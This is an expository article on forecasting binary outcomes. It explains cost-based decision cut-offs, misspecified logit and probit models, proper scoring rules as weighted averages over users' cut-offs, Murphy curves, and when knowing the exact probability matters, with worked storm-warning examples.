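# Predicting binary outcomes without the true probabilities, and why misspecified logit and probit models can predict poorly

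## Binary forecasts, cut-offs, and the logit and probit models

Binary prediction means forecasting an outcome that can take only two values, such as whether a borrower defaults or whether a storm reaches the harbour. An analyst usually estimates the probability of the outcome from the available information, most often with a logit or probit model, and then compares that probability with a cut-off to make a decision. Logit and probit models each assume a particular curve relating the information to the probability. When the real relationship follows a different curve, the estimated probabilities can fit the data reasonably well overall but still fall on the wrong side of the cut-off in many of the cases that matter.

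### The outcome and its probability

Suppose a fishing harbour has a storm warning service. Let Y be 1 if a storm arrives tomorrow and 0 if not. The covariates, x, are what the forecaster knows today, such as how far air pressure has fallen in the past three hours. The true probability, p(x), is the chance that Y is 1 given x, so it depends on what the forecaster knows. A second forecaster with satellite pictures as well as a barometer would have a different p(x), with more values close to 0 and 1, and both forecasters could be right.

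As Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2015) note in *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification*, p(x) is both the conditional mean of a binary outcome and its entire conditional distribution. If p(x) is 0.3, then the chance of no storm is 0.7, the mean of Y is 0.3 and its variance is 0.3 × 0.7. For most other quantities, the mean does not determine the distribution. An expected temperature of 2 degrees, for example, is compatible with a near-certain 2 degrees and with an even chance of −6 and 10.

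A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1, while a yes-or-no forecast is either 0 or 1 and amounts to choosing an action. Elliott and colleagues consider yes-or-no forecasts natural when the forecaster and the decision maker are the same person. Public forecasts of recessions or rain are usually probabilities, because their readers face different losses from a wrong decision.

### Where the cut-off comes from

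Suppose a fisherman who stays ashore on a calm day loses a catch worth 100 euros, while sailing into a storm leaves him 300 euros worse off than staying ashore would have. The first mistake is a false alarm and the second a miss. If the probability of a storm is p, staying ashore costs him (1 − p) × 100 on average and sailing costs him p × 300. At p = 0.2 the two figures are 80 and 60, so he should sail. At p = 0.3 they are 70 and 90, so he should stay. They balance at 0.25. In general, acting as if Y will be 1 pays when

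p(x) > c, where c = (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

So the fisherman should stay ashore at a 30% risk, even though a calm day is more than twice as likely as a storm. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, makes the same point about credit cards: a bank can be right to refuse a large payment that is most likely legitimate. In his illustration, the bank loses 20 dollars if it refuses an honest customer, who is annoyed, and gains 20 dollars if it refuses a fraudster. If it approves the payment, it earns 2% of the amount from an honest customer and loses the full amount to a fraudster. For a purchase of 1,000 dollars, a false alarm therefore costs 40 dollars and a miss costs 1,020, so the cut-off is just under 4%. For a purchase of 100 dollars, it is about 15%. Cut-offs can therefore vary from case to case, although a single fixed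 c is enough for most of the theory.

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so one can divide both by their sum. A false alarm then costs c, a miss costs 1 − c and a correct decision costs nothing. The cut-off score is the negative of this cost. Elliott and colleagues use this form for their own storm example, in which a fisherman has a cut-off of 0.25 and a restaurant owner has one of 0.75. For the restaurant owner, the more costly mistake is cutting staff for a storm that never comes. If the forecast probability of a storm is 0.5, the fisherman should stay in port and the restaurant should hire its full staff, so a single yes-or-no warning would mislead one of them.

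The "cost" of an error here means the loss compared with the correct decision for the same outcome, and this is easy to get wrong. Elliott and Lieli (2010), in *Predicting Binary Outcomes*, start from all four payoffs. Write u(a, y) for the payoff of action a when the outcome is y, with 0 and 1 in place of their −1 and 1. Their cut-off is then

c = [u(0,0) − u(1,0)] / [u(0,0) − u(1,0) + u(1,1) − u(0,1)].

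The numerator is the gain from being right when no storm comes, and the denominator is the sum of that gain and the gain from being right when one does. Meteorologists often use a shorter version. In Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* (2014), a user can pay C for protection or risk a loss L, and should pay when the probability exceeds C/L. If protection costs a tenth of the loss, the cut-off is 0.1. This agrees with the general formula because a user who doesn't protect before a storm loses L but saves C, so a miss costs L − C. Using L as the cost of a miss would instead give a cut-off of 1/11 in this example.

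Elkan found a related mistake in the cost table for a well-known set of German credit data. The table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and zero to both correct decisions. But refusing a loan produces the same cash flow whoever the applicant is, so the 1 is a forgone profit, measured from a different baseline than the 5. Correcting the mistake leaves the cut-off for refusal at 1/6, but it changes the total costs, so comparisons of the bank's results across different groups of customers are wrong if they use the original table.

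People have cut-offs even in decisions that don't involve money. Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues, in *Understanding how forecast users make decisions*, asked 74 people when they would act on a weather forecast. Most would plan a beach trip once the chance of warm, dry weather passed about 70%. They would generally leave a campsite at lower probabilities of dangerous wind, and the researchers advised forecast presenters to warn people at 30%. Software often applies a default cut-off regardless of the decision. In scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, the default for a binary classifier is 0.5, which suits someone for whom the two errors are equally bad. The documentation warns that this default is most likely not optimal for the task at hand.

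Weather services can supply probabilities by running a model many times from slightly different starting points and counting the runs that produce the event. In *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, Richardson recalls that he and Palmer turned to the cost-loss model in the late 1990s to explain these "ensembles" to users who found the usual skill measures hard to understand. An ensemble can be much more useful than a single yes-or-no forecast. For rainfall above 5 mm a day over Europe in summer 2014, Palmer and Richardson found that the single high-resolution forecast had no value for users with very low or very high cut-offs, who would have done better to rely on how often such rain normally falls. The ensemble was useful to a much wider range of users.

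Still, a probability forecast that scores well on the usual measures may not be the best one for a given decision. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective*, compared the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' ensemble with a machine-learning model, using forecasts for 2021. The two performed similarly on standard measures of temperature forecasts, particularly at long range. Raeth and Ludwig then simulated farmers deciding whether to protect crops against frost. For plants that die only at low temperatures, the machine-learning model gave the better estimate of what the farmers' decisions would cost. For plants damaged at higher temperatures, its lead shrank or reversed. The costs the simulated farmers incurred showed a similar trend. Raeth and Ludwig found no cost functions in the literature and had to invent them, so their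 results show that rankings can change with the task, but not how often they do for real farmers.

### Index, link and likelihood

The forecaster does not know p(x), so logit and probit models estimate it in two stages. They first compute an index, β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ and so on, which is a weighted sum of the covariates and can be any number. They then apply a link, G, an S-shaped curve that turns the index into a probability. For an index z, the logit model uses the logistic curve, e^z / (1 + e^z), and the probit model uses the standard normal distribution function, Φ(z).

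Suppose the harbour's index is −3 + 0.5x, where x is the fall in pressure in hectopascals. With a logistic link, a fall of 4 gives a storm probability of 0.27 and a fall of 8 gives 0.73. The probability passes the fisherman's cut-off at a fall of 3.8 and the restaurant owner's at 8.2. These crossing points, the values of x at which p(x) moves from one side of a cut-off to the other, are all that either person needs from the model to decide.

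The S-shape came from insecticide research. In *Qualitative Variables*, a 2026 history of these models, Greene traces the probit to Chester Bliss, who in 1934 supposed that each insect has its own resistance and dies when the dose exceeds it. If resistance follows a normal distribution, the share of insects killed at each dose follows the cumulative normal curve, which is S-shaped. Economists adopted the idea of a threshold. In their version, Y is 1 when the index plus an unobserved error is above zero, and the distribution of the error determines the link. In 1951, Joseph Berkson argued for the logistic curve largely on the grounds that it made the arithmetic easier.

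The logit and probit curves are hard to tell apart in the middle of their range. Greene explains that logit weights are roughly 1.6 times probit weights because the normal density is about 0.4 at its centre and the logistic density is 0.25. For example, a probit index of 1 gives a probability of 0.84, and a logit index of 1.6 gives 0.83.

Analysts nearly always choose the weights by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. Each day in the records adds a term to a sum, ln G(index) if it was stormy and ln[1 − G(index)] if it was calm, and the computer searches for the weights that give the highest total. In the harbour example, a day with a fall of 8 adds −0.31 if a storm followed and −1.31 if none did. The sum does not account for how a missed storm or a false alarm affects the user, and Elliott and Lieli object to this omission.

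If the model is right, the omission is harmless. Maximum likelihood is then consistent, so the estimated weights converge to the true ones as data accumulate. It is also efficient, so under standard conditions no other estimator has a smaller variance in large samples. The fitted probabilities converge to p(x), which serves the fisherman and the restaurant owner equally well. Lucas Parra and co-authors showed in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* that, when the model includes the true probabilities, applying the cut-off to the maximum-likelihood estimate is the best possible procedure in the limit. An analyst can therefore fit the model once and consider the costs only when choosing the cut-off.

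That convenience, together with available software, made likelihood the default method. According to Greene, all the main econometric packages offered probit and logit by the mid-1980s. He searched Google Scholar for 2025 and found more than 16,000 items mentioning the logit model, more than 12,000 mentioning the probit, and more than 4,000 mentioning the linear probability model, which uses the index itself as the probability and can produce values below 0 or above 1.

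### How the model can be wrong

A model is misspecified when no choice of weights makes it equal to p(x). Horowitz and Savin (2001), in *Binary Response Models*, call the assumption that the analyst knows the functional form "restrictive and unrealistic". Maximum likelihood still converges to a limiting fit as the data grow, but that fit is no longer guaranteed to equal p(x).

A model can have the right index but the wrong link. Ramalho and Ramalho (2012), in *Alternative Versions of the RESET Test for Binary Response Index Models*, give several alternatives to the logit and probit curves. The cauchit approaches 0 and 1 more slowly, while the complementary log-log is lopsided, rising slowly at low probabilities and steeply near 1. If the weights are correct and the true link always increases, a model with the wrong link still ranks the days correctly from safest to most dangerous, but it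 puts the cut-off at the wrong point in that ranking.

Greene thinks this worry is overdone, at least for the choice between logit and probit. Using German survey data on 3,377 people, he estimated how much being female raises the probability of having visited a doctor. Seven models, including the linear one, gave answers between 0.134 and 0.137. That is good evidence about average effects, which are what most social scientists want, but weaker evidence about where the probability crosses a cut-off, especially an extreme one. At a probit index of −3 the probability is 0.13%, while the corresponding logit index of −4.8 gives 0.82%. Someone who would evacuate a campsite at a risk of 0.5% would therefore evacuate if they used the logit model but not if they used the probit.

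The index may be wrong even when the link is right. Suppose storms at the harbour follow sharp rises in pressure as well as sharp falls. Then p(x) is high at both ends and low in the middle, so it crosses the fisherman's cut-off twice. A model whose index is linear in x can cross the cut-off only once, whatever its weights. Adding a squared term would fix this. Omitting a relevant covariate also causes trouble, and more than in linear regression, where omitting a variable unrelated to the others does not bias their coefficients. Ramalho and Ramalho show that in a binary model, the probability given the remaining covariates is an average of the link over the missing one. This average generally has a different shape from the link, so a logit or probit curve in the remaining covariates cannot reproduce it, even though it is the correct p(x) for a forecaster who never sees the missing variable.

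The third possibility is that the spread of the unobserved error changes with x. If its variance is s(x), the probability becomes G(index / √s(x)). Suppose the error is twice as widely spread on days when pressure falls by less than 6. The probability still reaches 0.5 at a fall of 6, where the index is zero, but the fisherman's crossing point moves from 3.8 to 1.6. If he keeps using the original formula, he will sail on days when he should stay in. Linear regression coefficients remain consistent under uneven spread, but the standard logit and probit estimators do not, as Sarrias (2023) notes in *Estimating Heteroskedastic and Instrumental Variable Models for Binary Outcome Variables in R*. Greene adds that binary data contain no information about the error's variance, so a probit with uneven spread is indistinguishable from an ordinary probit with a rescaled index, and ignoring the uneven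 spread amounts in practice to using the wrong index.

Faulty records can also distort the curve. If the harbour log omits one storm in five, the misclassification formula that Ramalho and Ramalho use gives a recorded probability of 0.8 times the true one. A true risk of 0.9 is then recorded as 0.72, just under the restaurant owner's cut-off.

### Two meanings of "score"

The literature uses "score" for two different things. A scoring rule rates a forecast probability by comparing it with the outcome, and a proper scoring rule has its highest expected value when the forecaster reports the true probability. If the forecast probability of a storm is 0.3 and no storm comes, the log score is ln 0.7, or about −0.36, and the Brier score, which is minus the squared error, is −0.09. Maximum likelihood maximizes the sum of the log scores. Neither score depends on who uses the forecast.

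The other kind of score measures how good decisions are. On the same day, the fisherman stayed ashore unnecessarily and has a cut-off score of −0.25, while the restaurant owner ignored the forecast and scores 0. Charles Manski's "maximum score" estimator, from 1975, uses this second kind of score. It chooses the weights whose index has the correct sign as often as possible, positive when Y is 1 and negative when Y is 0. Elliott and Lieli treat it as the special case in which both errors are equally bad for everyone, so c is 0.5.

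The two kinds of score can favour different estimates on the same data. Greene simulated 3,377 outcomes from a probit model with known weights, then fitted them by maximum score and by probit. Maximum score got 1,909 more signs right than wrong and the probit got 1,892, a difference of about nine correct predictions. But the maximum-score weights were far from the true ones. Maximum score estimated the weight on being married at 0.93, while the probit estimated −0.09 and the true value was −0.08. Maximum score did better on the measure it maximises, in the sample it was fitted to, but it supplied no probabilities from which to compute a log score.

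## Proper scoring rules as averages over yes-or-no decisions

Every proper scoring rule for probabilities is a weighted average of cut-off scores, which evaluate yes-or-no decisions. The weights determine which users' decisions count most and how large the penalty is for a wrong probability.

### Honest and dishonest reports

Suppose the harbour pays its forecaster by results. Write S(q, 1) for the score of reporting a probability q when a storm comes, and S(q, 0) for the score when none does. If the true probability is p, the expected score is

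p S(q, 1) + (1 − p) S(q, 0).

The score is proper if, for every p, no report has a higher expected score than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Many authors instead treat scores as penalties to be minimized. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) do this in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, and warn that both conventions are in use.

Their review credits Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to devise a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't "play". Some natural-looking scores fail this test. One is minus the absolute error, which is −(1 − q) if a storm comes and −q if not. At p = 0.3, an honest forecaster expects −0.42, while one who reports 0 expects −0.3. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives an even stranger example. An urn holds a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone draws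 one at random. Whichever ball comes out, a person who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has a total absolute error of 4/3, while a person who gives each colour 0 has a total of only 1.

Squaring the error solves the problem. It is convenient to work with half the Brier score, −(y − q)²/2, where y is the outcome. Its expected value is

−p(1 − q)²/2 − (1 − p)q²/2,

and the derivative with respect to q is p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q, which simplifies to p − q. The expected score therefore rises until q reaches p and falls afterwards, so the honest report is the only best one. For the log score, the expected value is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and the derivative is

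p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q) / [q(1 − q)].

This has the same sign as p − q, so the log score is strictly proper too.

Adjusting a proper score can make it improper. Meteorologists often report a "skill score", which is the improvement over a reference forecast, such as the usual frequency of storms, divided by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that, for the Brier skill score, the gain from dishonest reports becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

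### One user's score

A user with cut-off c acts if the report is above c. The expected cut-off score is −(1 − p)c for acting and −p(1 − c) for not acting. The difference is p − c, so acting is better exactly when p is above c. An honest report therefore always leads to the better action, which makes the cut-off score proper.

It is not strictly proper, because any other report on the same side of c leads to the same action. Suppose the true probability of a storm is 0.3. The fisherman, whose cut-off is 0.25, stays ashore if the report is 0.26, 0.3 or 0.99, and the expected score is −0.175 in each case. He goes to sea if the report is 0.25 or less, and the expected score is then −0.225. If p equals c, all reports have the same expected score.

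The same is true of the usual measure of accuracy, which is the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct at a cut-off of 0.5. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) studies ways of combining two probabilities for the same question. Given 0.3 and 0.8, averaging them produces 0.55, while multiplying their odds produces 0.63. Both are above 0.5, so the two methods get the same accuracy score in this case, but a user with a cut-off of 0.6 would act only on the 0.63.

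### From one user to many

Suppose the forecaster's pay depends on both the fisherman's score and the restaurant owner's, with cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.75. These cut-offs create three ranges: up to 0.25, above 0.25 and up to 0.75, and above 0.75. Reports in the same range still tie, and the best are those in the range that contains p. Adding a user with a cut-off of 0.5 splits the middle range in two. With users at every possible cut-off, the ranges shrink to single points, so only the true probability is best.

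Let ν(c) be the weight on users with cut-off c. If a storm comes, the users who lose are those who didn't act, whose cut-offs are q or higher, and each loses 1 − c. If no storm comes, users with cut-offs below q lose c each. Adding up their losses gives

S(q, 1) = −∫ (1 − c) ν(c) dc, for c from q to 1,

S(q, 0) = −∫ c ν(c) dc, for c from 0 to q.

Any non-negative weights produce a proper score in this way. The score is strictly proper if every interval of cut-offs has positive weight.

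The converse is more surprising. Apart from constants that depend only on the outcome, and under mild technical conditions, every proper score for a binary event has this form, even if its inventor had no users in mind. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a short proof for smooth scores. If a score is proper, its expected value peaks at q = p, so the derivative there must be zero:

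p S′(p, 1) + (1 − p) S′(p, 0) = 0.

Since this holds for every p, S′(q, 1)/(1 − q) must equal −S′(q, 0)/q at every q. We call this common value ν(q). It can't be negative, because a proper score never falls when the forecast moves closer to the outcome. Integrating S′(q, 1) = (1 − q)ν(q) and S′(q, 0) = −qν(q) gives the two formulas above. The derivative of the expected score is (p − q)ν(q), where ν(q) is 1 for the half Brier score and 1/[q(1 − q)] for the log score.

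Several people discovered this result. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, wanted to mark exams in which students give probabilities for the possible answers. They looked for marking schemes under which students, whatever their knowledge, could maximise their expected marks only by being honest, and found the condition linking the two derivatives. Leonard Savage published a geometric version in 1971. Schervish (1989), in *A general method for comparing probability assessors*, proved the integral form for scores that need not be smooth, so it also covers the cut-off score, which puts all its weight at one point. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), David Hand later rediscovered the result independently. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, compare the result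 loosely to Fourier analysis, which breaks a signal into simple waves.

The theorem can also be used to construct new scores. Elliott and colleagues start with S(q, 1) = q, whose derivative is 1. The weight is therefore 1/(1 − c), and integrating −c/(1 − c) from 0 to q gives S(q, 0) = q + ln(1 − q). This score is strictly proper and gives the most weight to users with high cut-offs, like the restaurant owner. Using 1/c as the weight instead favors users with low cut-offs.

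### The weights behind common scores

The table below gives the weights for four standard scores. The last column shows each score's weight at a cut-off of 0.05 or 0.95 (the two are equal) relative to its weight at 0.5.

| Score | If Y = 1 | If Y = 0 | ν(c) | Relative weight at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Brier | −(1 − q)²/2 | −q²/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Log | ln q | ln(1 − q) | 1/[c(1 − c)] | 5.3 |
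| Spherical | q/√(1 − 2q + 2q²) | (1 − q)/√(1 − 2q + 2q²) | (1 − 2c + 2c²)^(−3/2) | 0.4 |
| Boosting | −√[(1 − q)/q] | −√[q/(1 − q)] | ½[c(1 − c)]^(−3/2) | 12 |

The Brier score gives every cut-off equal weight. Levinstein describes a bet for which equal weighting is exactly right. The bet pays 2 dollars if the event happens, and its price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2 dollars. The spherical score gives the most weight to cut-offs near 0.5 and suits decisions that depend on which outcome is more likely. Levinstein's examples are deciding whether to cancel a picnic or buy baseball tickets in advance when it may rain.

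The log score gives more weight to decision-makers with cut-offs near 0 or 1, such as someone who would evacuate at a small risk or a bank deciding whether to block a large card payment. The boosting score gives them even more weight.

Elliott and colleagues suggest reading ν(c) as the density of cut-offs among the people a forecaster wants to inform, but the weights also reflect how much is at stake. In a cut-off score, the costs of the two errors add up to 1, whereas the fisherman's add up to 400 euros. In a total measured in euros, he therefore counts ten times as much as a neighbour with the same cut-off whose costs add up to 40 euros. Levinstein considers one person facing uncertain future decisions, and makes the weight the probability of facing a decision multiplied by its expected stakes. If that person is equally likely to face a decision with a cut-off of 1/2 and stakes of 1, or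 one with a cut-off of 2/3 and stakes of 15, the second gets fifteen times the weight.

For the log and boosting scores, the density reading can't be literally true. Their weights rise so steeply near 0 and 1 that the total is infinite, and no real population has infinitely many users or infinite stakes. As a result, a single forecast can make the mean penalty infinite. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares day-ahead forecasts of solar flares from 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a respectable mean Brier penalty of 0.184 but an infinite mean log penalty, because at least one forecast gave zero probability to an outcome that then occurred.

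Whether that is too harsh depends on the decisions. Levinstein considers the chance that a house will burn down in the next year. An owner who puts it at 1% will pay much more for insurance than one who puts it at 0.01%, so differences between small probabilities matter, as they do in the log score. But there is no practical difference between one in a million and one in ten million. A realistic weight function would rise as the probability falls towards 0, then drop when the probability is very close to 0.

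All four scores in the table are symmetric, so they give a user with a cut-off of 0.1 the same weight as one with a cut-off of 0.9. This symmetry is a convention, and Elliott and colleagues see no obvious reason why it should suit forecasts in general. In medicine, where missing a disease may be much worse than ordering an unnecessary test, *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) proposes replacing the Brier score's uniform weights with asymmetric ones.

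Hand used the same reasoning to criticise the area under the ROC curve, a popular measure equal to the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen negative one. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, he showed that when forecast probabilities match the observed frequencies, this measure is also an average over decisions, but with a distribution of costs that nobody would choose deliberately.

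### What a wrong probability costs

Regret is the expected score lost by reporting q when the truth is p. For a single user it is easy to find. If the cut-off does not lie between p and q, both numbers lead to the same action and the regret is zero. If it does lie between them, the user takes the wrong action and loses |c − p|, the difference between the two expected scores worked out earlier. Adding up over users gives

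regret = ∫ |c − p| ν(c) dc, for c between p and q.

Suppose the chance of a storm is 0.90 and the forecaster reports 0.757. The fisherman and the restaurant owner lose nothing, since both numbers are above their cut-offs. A user with a cut-off of 0.95 also loses nothing, since they should not act on either number. Only users with cut-offs from 0.757 up to 0.90 lose, because they should act and don't. At a cut-off of 0.80, the loss is 0.10 per unit of stakes. If that user's false alarms cost 320 euros and misses cost 80, not acting costs 72 euros on average and acting costs 32, so the wrong report costs 40 euros. At a cut-off of 0.89, the loss is only 0.01 per unit of stakes, because acting and not acting cost that user nearly the same on average.

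The half Brier score gives every cut-off a weight of 1. The affected cut-offs make up 0.143 of the range and the average loss among them is 0.0715, so the regret is about 0.010. In general, the regret is the integral of |c − p| between p and q, which equals (q − p)²/2. Most users lose nothing, but those with cut-offs just above 0.757 lose almost 0.143 each.

For the log score, the integral takes one more step. When q is below p, the quantity to integrate from q to p is (p − c)/[c(1 − c)], which equals p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c). The result is

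p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)],

and the formula is the same when q is above p. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one distribution is from another. In the example it is about 0.067. That figure isn't comparable with the half Brier regret of 0.010, since multiplying a score by a constant changes its regrets without changing which report is best. Comparisons within one score are more informative. Reporting 0.143 too low costs 0.010 under half Brier whatever the truth is. Under the log score it costs 0.043 if the truth is 0.5, 0.067 if it is 0.9 and 0.127 if it is 0.99.

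The log score also penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence here. If the truth is 0.757 and the report is 0.90, the regret is 0.085, compared with 0.067 when the two are swapped. The same users are affected, but the heavily weighted ones near 0.90 now have the largest losses because their cut-offs are furthest from the truth. Gneiting and Raftery cite a result of Savage's that swapping the truth and the report always leaves the regret unchanged only for scores whose regret depends on the squared gap between p and q, as it does for Brier.

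Savage's geometric version shows the regret on a graph. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest report when the true probability is p. For half Brier this is −p(1 − p)/2, a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at 0.5, where the outcome is hardest to predict. If the report stays fixed at q while p varies, the expected score follows a straight line tangent to the curve at p = q. The regret is the vertical gap between the curve and this line. The gap grows faster where the curve bends more sharply, and ν(c) is the second derivative of G at c.

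For a single user, G consists of two straight lines that meet in a corner at c, so the score changes only when the report crosses c. A strictly proper score needs a G with no straight stretches. Gneiting and Raftery made Savage's argument rigorous and found that it covers slightly more scores than Schervish's theorem, which requires some continuity at the endpoints.

### Rankings and the Murphy curve

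The true probabilities have the best expected score under every proper scoring rule. But Waghmare and Ziegel stress that two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data, because the forecasts may be wrong in different places and the scores weight those places differently. In the solar flare comparison, the Korean forecasts beat those from Trinity College Dublin on the Brier score, with a mean penalty of 0.184 against 0.193. The Dublin forecasts won on the log score, where their mean penalty was 0.587 and the Korean forecasts' was infinite.

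One way round the problem is to look at all the cut-offs before averaging. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, proposed plotting a forecaster's mean cut-off score against c. They named it after Murphy, who drew similar diagrams in 1977 to show the expense of relying on a forecast and its value compared with relying on the event's usual frequency. Machine-learning researchers had already proposed the same plot, calling it the "Brier curve".

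A record of four days is enough to draw such a curve. Suppose the forecasts were 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and storms came on the second and fourth days. With a cut-off of 0.25, the fisherman stays ashore on the last three days. His only mistake is a false alarm on the third day, so his average loss is 0.25/4, or 0.0625. A user with a cut-off of 0.5 misses the storm on the second day and has a false alarm on the third, for an average loss of 0.25. The restaurant owner misses only the storm on the second day and also loses 0.0625 on average. Repeating this for every c gives the whole curve. The calculation uses only forecasts and outcomes, so it doesn't require the true probabilities.

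Dimitriadis and colleagues plot twice the loss, so lower is better. Because the losses are doubled, the height of the curve at 0.5 is the share of wrong predictions, which is two out of four here. The area under the curve is the mean Brier penalty, which is 0.225. Other proper scores are weighted areas under the same curve.

If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, the first forecaster does at least as well for every user and on every proper score. In the solar flare data, the curve for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration was below the Korean agency's, so the choice between them doesn't depend on the intended use. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) notes that when two curves cross, one can construct two proper scores that give opposite rankings of the forecasters. One score puts most of its weight where the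 first curve is lower, and the other puts most of its weight where the second is lower.

Even a forecaster who knows p(x) has an expected loss curve above zero, because the weather remains uncertain. On a day with a 0.90 chance of a storm, a user with a cut-off of 0.80 who makes the right decision still expects to lose 0.08, or 0.16 on the doubled scale. Reporting 0.757 instead of 0.90 raises the expected loss at cut-offs between those two values and leaves it unchanged at all others.

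## What must be known to make the best prediction

A user with one fixed cut-off only needs to know whether p(x) is above or below it. Getting the best expected score under a strictly proper scoring rule requires the exact value of p(x), because no other forecast achieves that score. Comparing two forecasts requires only a record of the forecasts and outcomes. An argument for one of these claims doesn't establish the others.

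### The side of the cut-off

For a single user, acting beats not acting by p(x) − c per unit of stakes, so the decision depends only on the sign of this difference. Any function that is positive where p(x) is above c, and zero or negative elsewhere, leads to the same action at every x, and so to the same payoff every day, not just on average.

Elliott and Lieli conclude that full knowledge of p(x) is "sufficient but not necessary" for making the best prediction. They build on Manski and Thompson's *Estimation of best predictors of binary response* (1989), whose results cover cases where one kind of error is worse than the other. Mayer and Wu point out in *Note on optimal predictors of binary response* (2007) that the familiar cut-off of 1/2 for equally bad errors is a special case of Manski and Thompson's results.

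In an earlier example, storms at the harbour follow sharp rises in pressure as well as sharp falls. Let x be the change in pressure, up to 8 hectopascals either way, and let the probability of a storm be p(x) = 0.05 + x²/80. A rival forecaster uses 0.2 + |x|/80 instead.

| Change in pressure, up or down | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
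| Rival forecast | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.30 |

The rival's curve is nearly flat, and at a change of 8 it gives a 30% chance of a storm when the true chance is 85%. But both curves cross the fisherman's cut-off of 0.25 at −4 and 4, so he sails on the same days whichever he uses. If changes of 0, 2, 6 and 8 are equally common, his errors cost him an average of 27.50 euros a day with either curve. He could also do without a curve and stay ashore whenever the pressure has changed by more than 4 in either direction.

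Suppose another forecast equals p(x) except at a change of 2, where it gives 0.26 instead of 0.10. Its average regret on the half Brier score is only 0.003, against 0.049 for the rival. But it keeps the fisherman ashore on days when he should sail, at an expected cost of 60 euros each time, and his average daily cost rises to 42.50 euros. Dominitz and Manski (2025) observe in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* that a larger gap between the estimate and the truth doesn't necessarily mean more wrong decisions.

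The cut-off may also vary with x, as it did for Elkan's card payments. Elliott and Lieli mention a development bank that values a repaid loan more when the borrower is needier. They also mention countries deciding whether to admit a foreign plant, whose traits help predict both whether it will become invasive and how much damage it would do if it did. The user then needs to know where p(x) crosses a curve c(x) rather than a fixed level.

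### Counting the crossings

Sometimes knowing the general shape of p(x) leaves little else to find out. If p(x) always increases with x, it can cross a fixed cut-off only once, so the user only needs to find the value of x where it crosses. According to Elliott and Lieli, Manski and Thompson used this fact to justify linear prediction rules without assuming a particular link function.

A logit or probit model with one covariate and a linear index also crosses the cutoff only once, so the choice of link doesn't change which decisions the model can produce. It can only affect the estimated crossing point.

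Dominitz and Manski calculated how much it helps to know that p(x) never decreases. They took a covariate with four equally common values and considered 194,481 combinations of true probabilities. For each combination, they worked out the decisions that several methods would produce with unlimited data. They then recorded each method's maximum regret, the largest expected loss over all the combinations. With a cut-off of 0.5, the maximum regret of a linear yes-or-no rule chosen to make the fewest errors fell from 0.13 with no restriction on p(x) to zero when p(x) could not decrease. For a logit curve fitted by least squares, it fell from 0.31 to 0.05.

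So a rule with one crossing can be perfect even when the analyst knows little else about p(x), but that result depended on building the rule for the right cut-off. When the cut-offs ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 across the four covariate values, the same rule had a maximum regret of 0.15, even with the same restriction on p(x).

If p(x) can both rise and fall, it may cross the cutoff more than once, and a polynomial can change sign at each crossing. In the harbour example, the crossings are at −4 and 4, and the polynomial (x + 4)(x − 4) = x² − 16 is positive exactly when the fisherman should stay ashore. A polynomial of degree d can change sign up to d times, so with one covariate the analyst needs to know only the maximum number of crossings to choose a sufficiently flexible rule.

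Elliott and Lieli's Proposition 1 extends this to several covariates that affect the decision through a single index, which is a weighted sum of the covariates. Suppose that p(x) is above c exactly when some function of the index is above a fixed level, and that this function crosses the level a finite number of times. Then some polynomial in the covariates has the right sign everywhere, except perhaps on a set of points with zero volume. The proof uses one factor for each crossing, as in the harbour example, and a squared factor wherever the function touches the level without crossing it. Multiplying out the factors gives an ordinary polynomial in the covariates, including products of different covariates.

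In one of their examples, two covariates enter through the index σ = 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂, and p(x) is the logistic function of

(1.5 − 0.1σ) / exp(0.25σ + 0.1σ² − 0.4σ³).

No logit model with a finite polynomial in the covariates can reproduce this curve. But the curve crosses a cut-off of 0.75 only three times, so a cubic polynomial in x₁ and x₂ can get every decision right.

Terms that improve the fit to p(x) without allowing another change of sign therefore can't improve the best available decisions. The analyst still has to judge how many crossings to allow, because the argument doesn't determine that number. Without a single index, the places where p(x) equals c generally form curves or surfaces instead of a short list of points, and Elliott and Lieli acknowledge that it is then harder to give concrete guidance.

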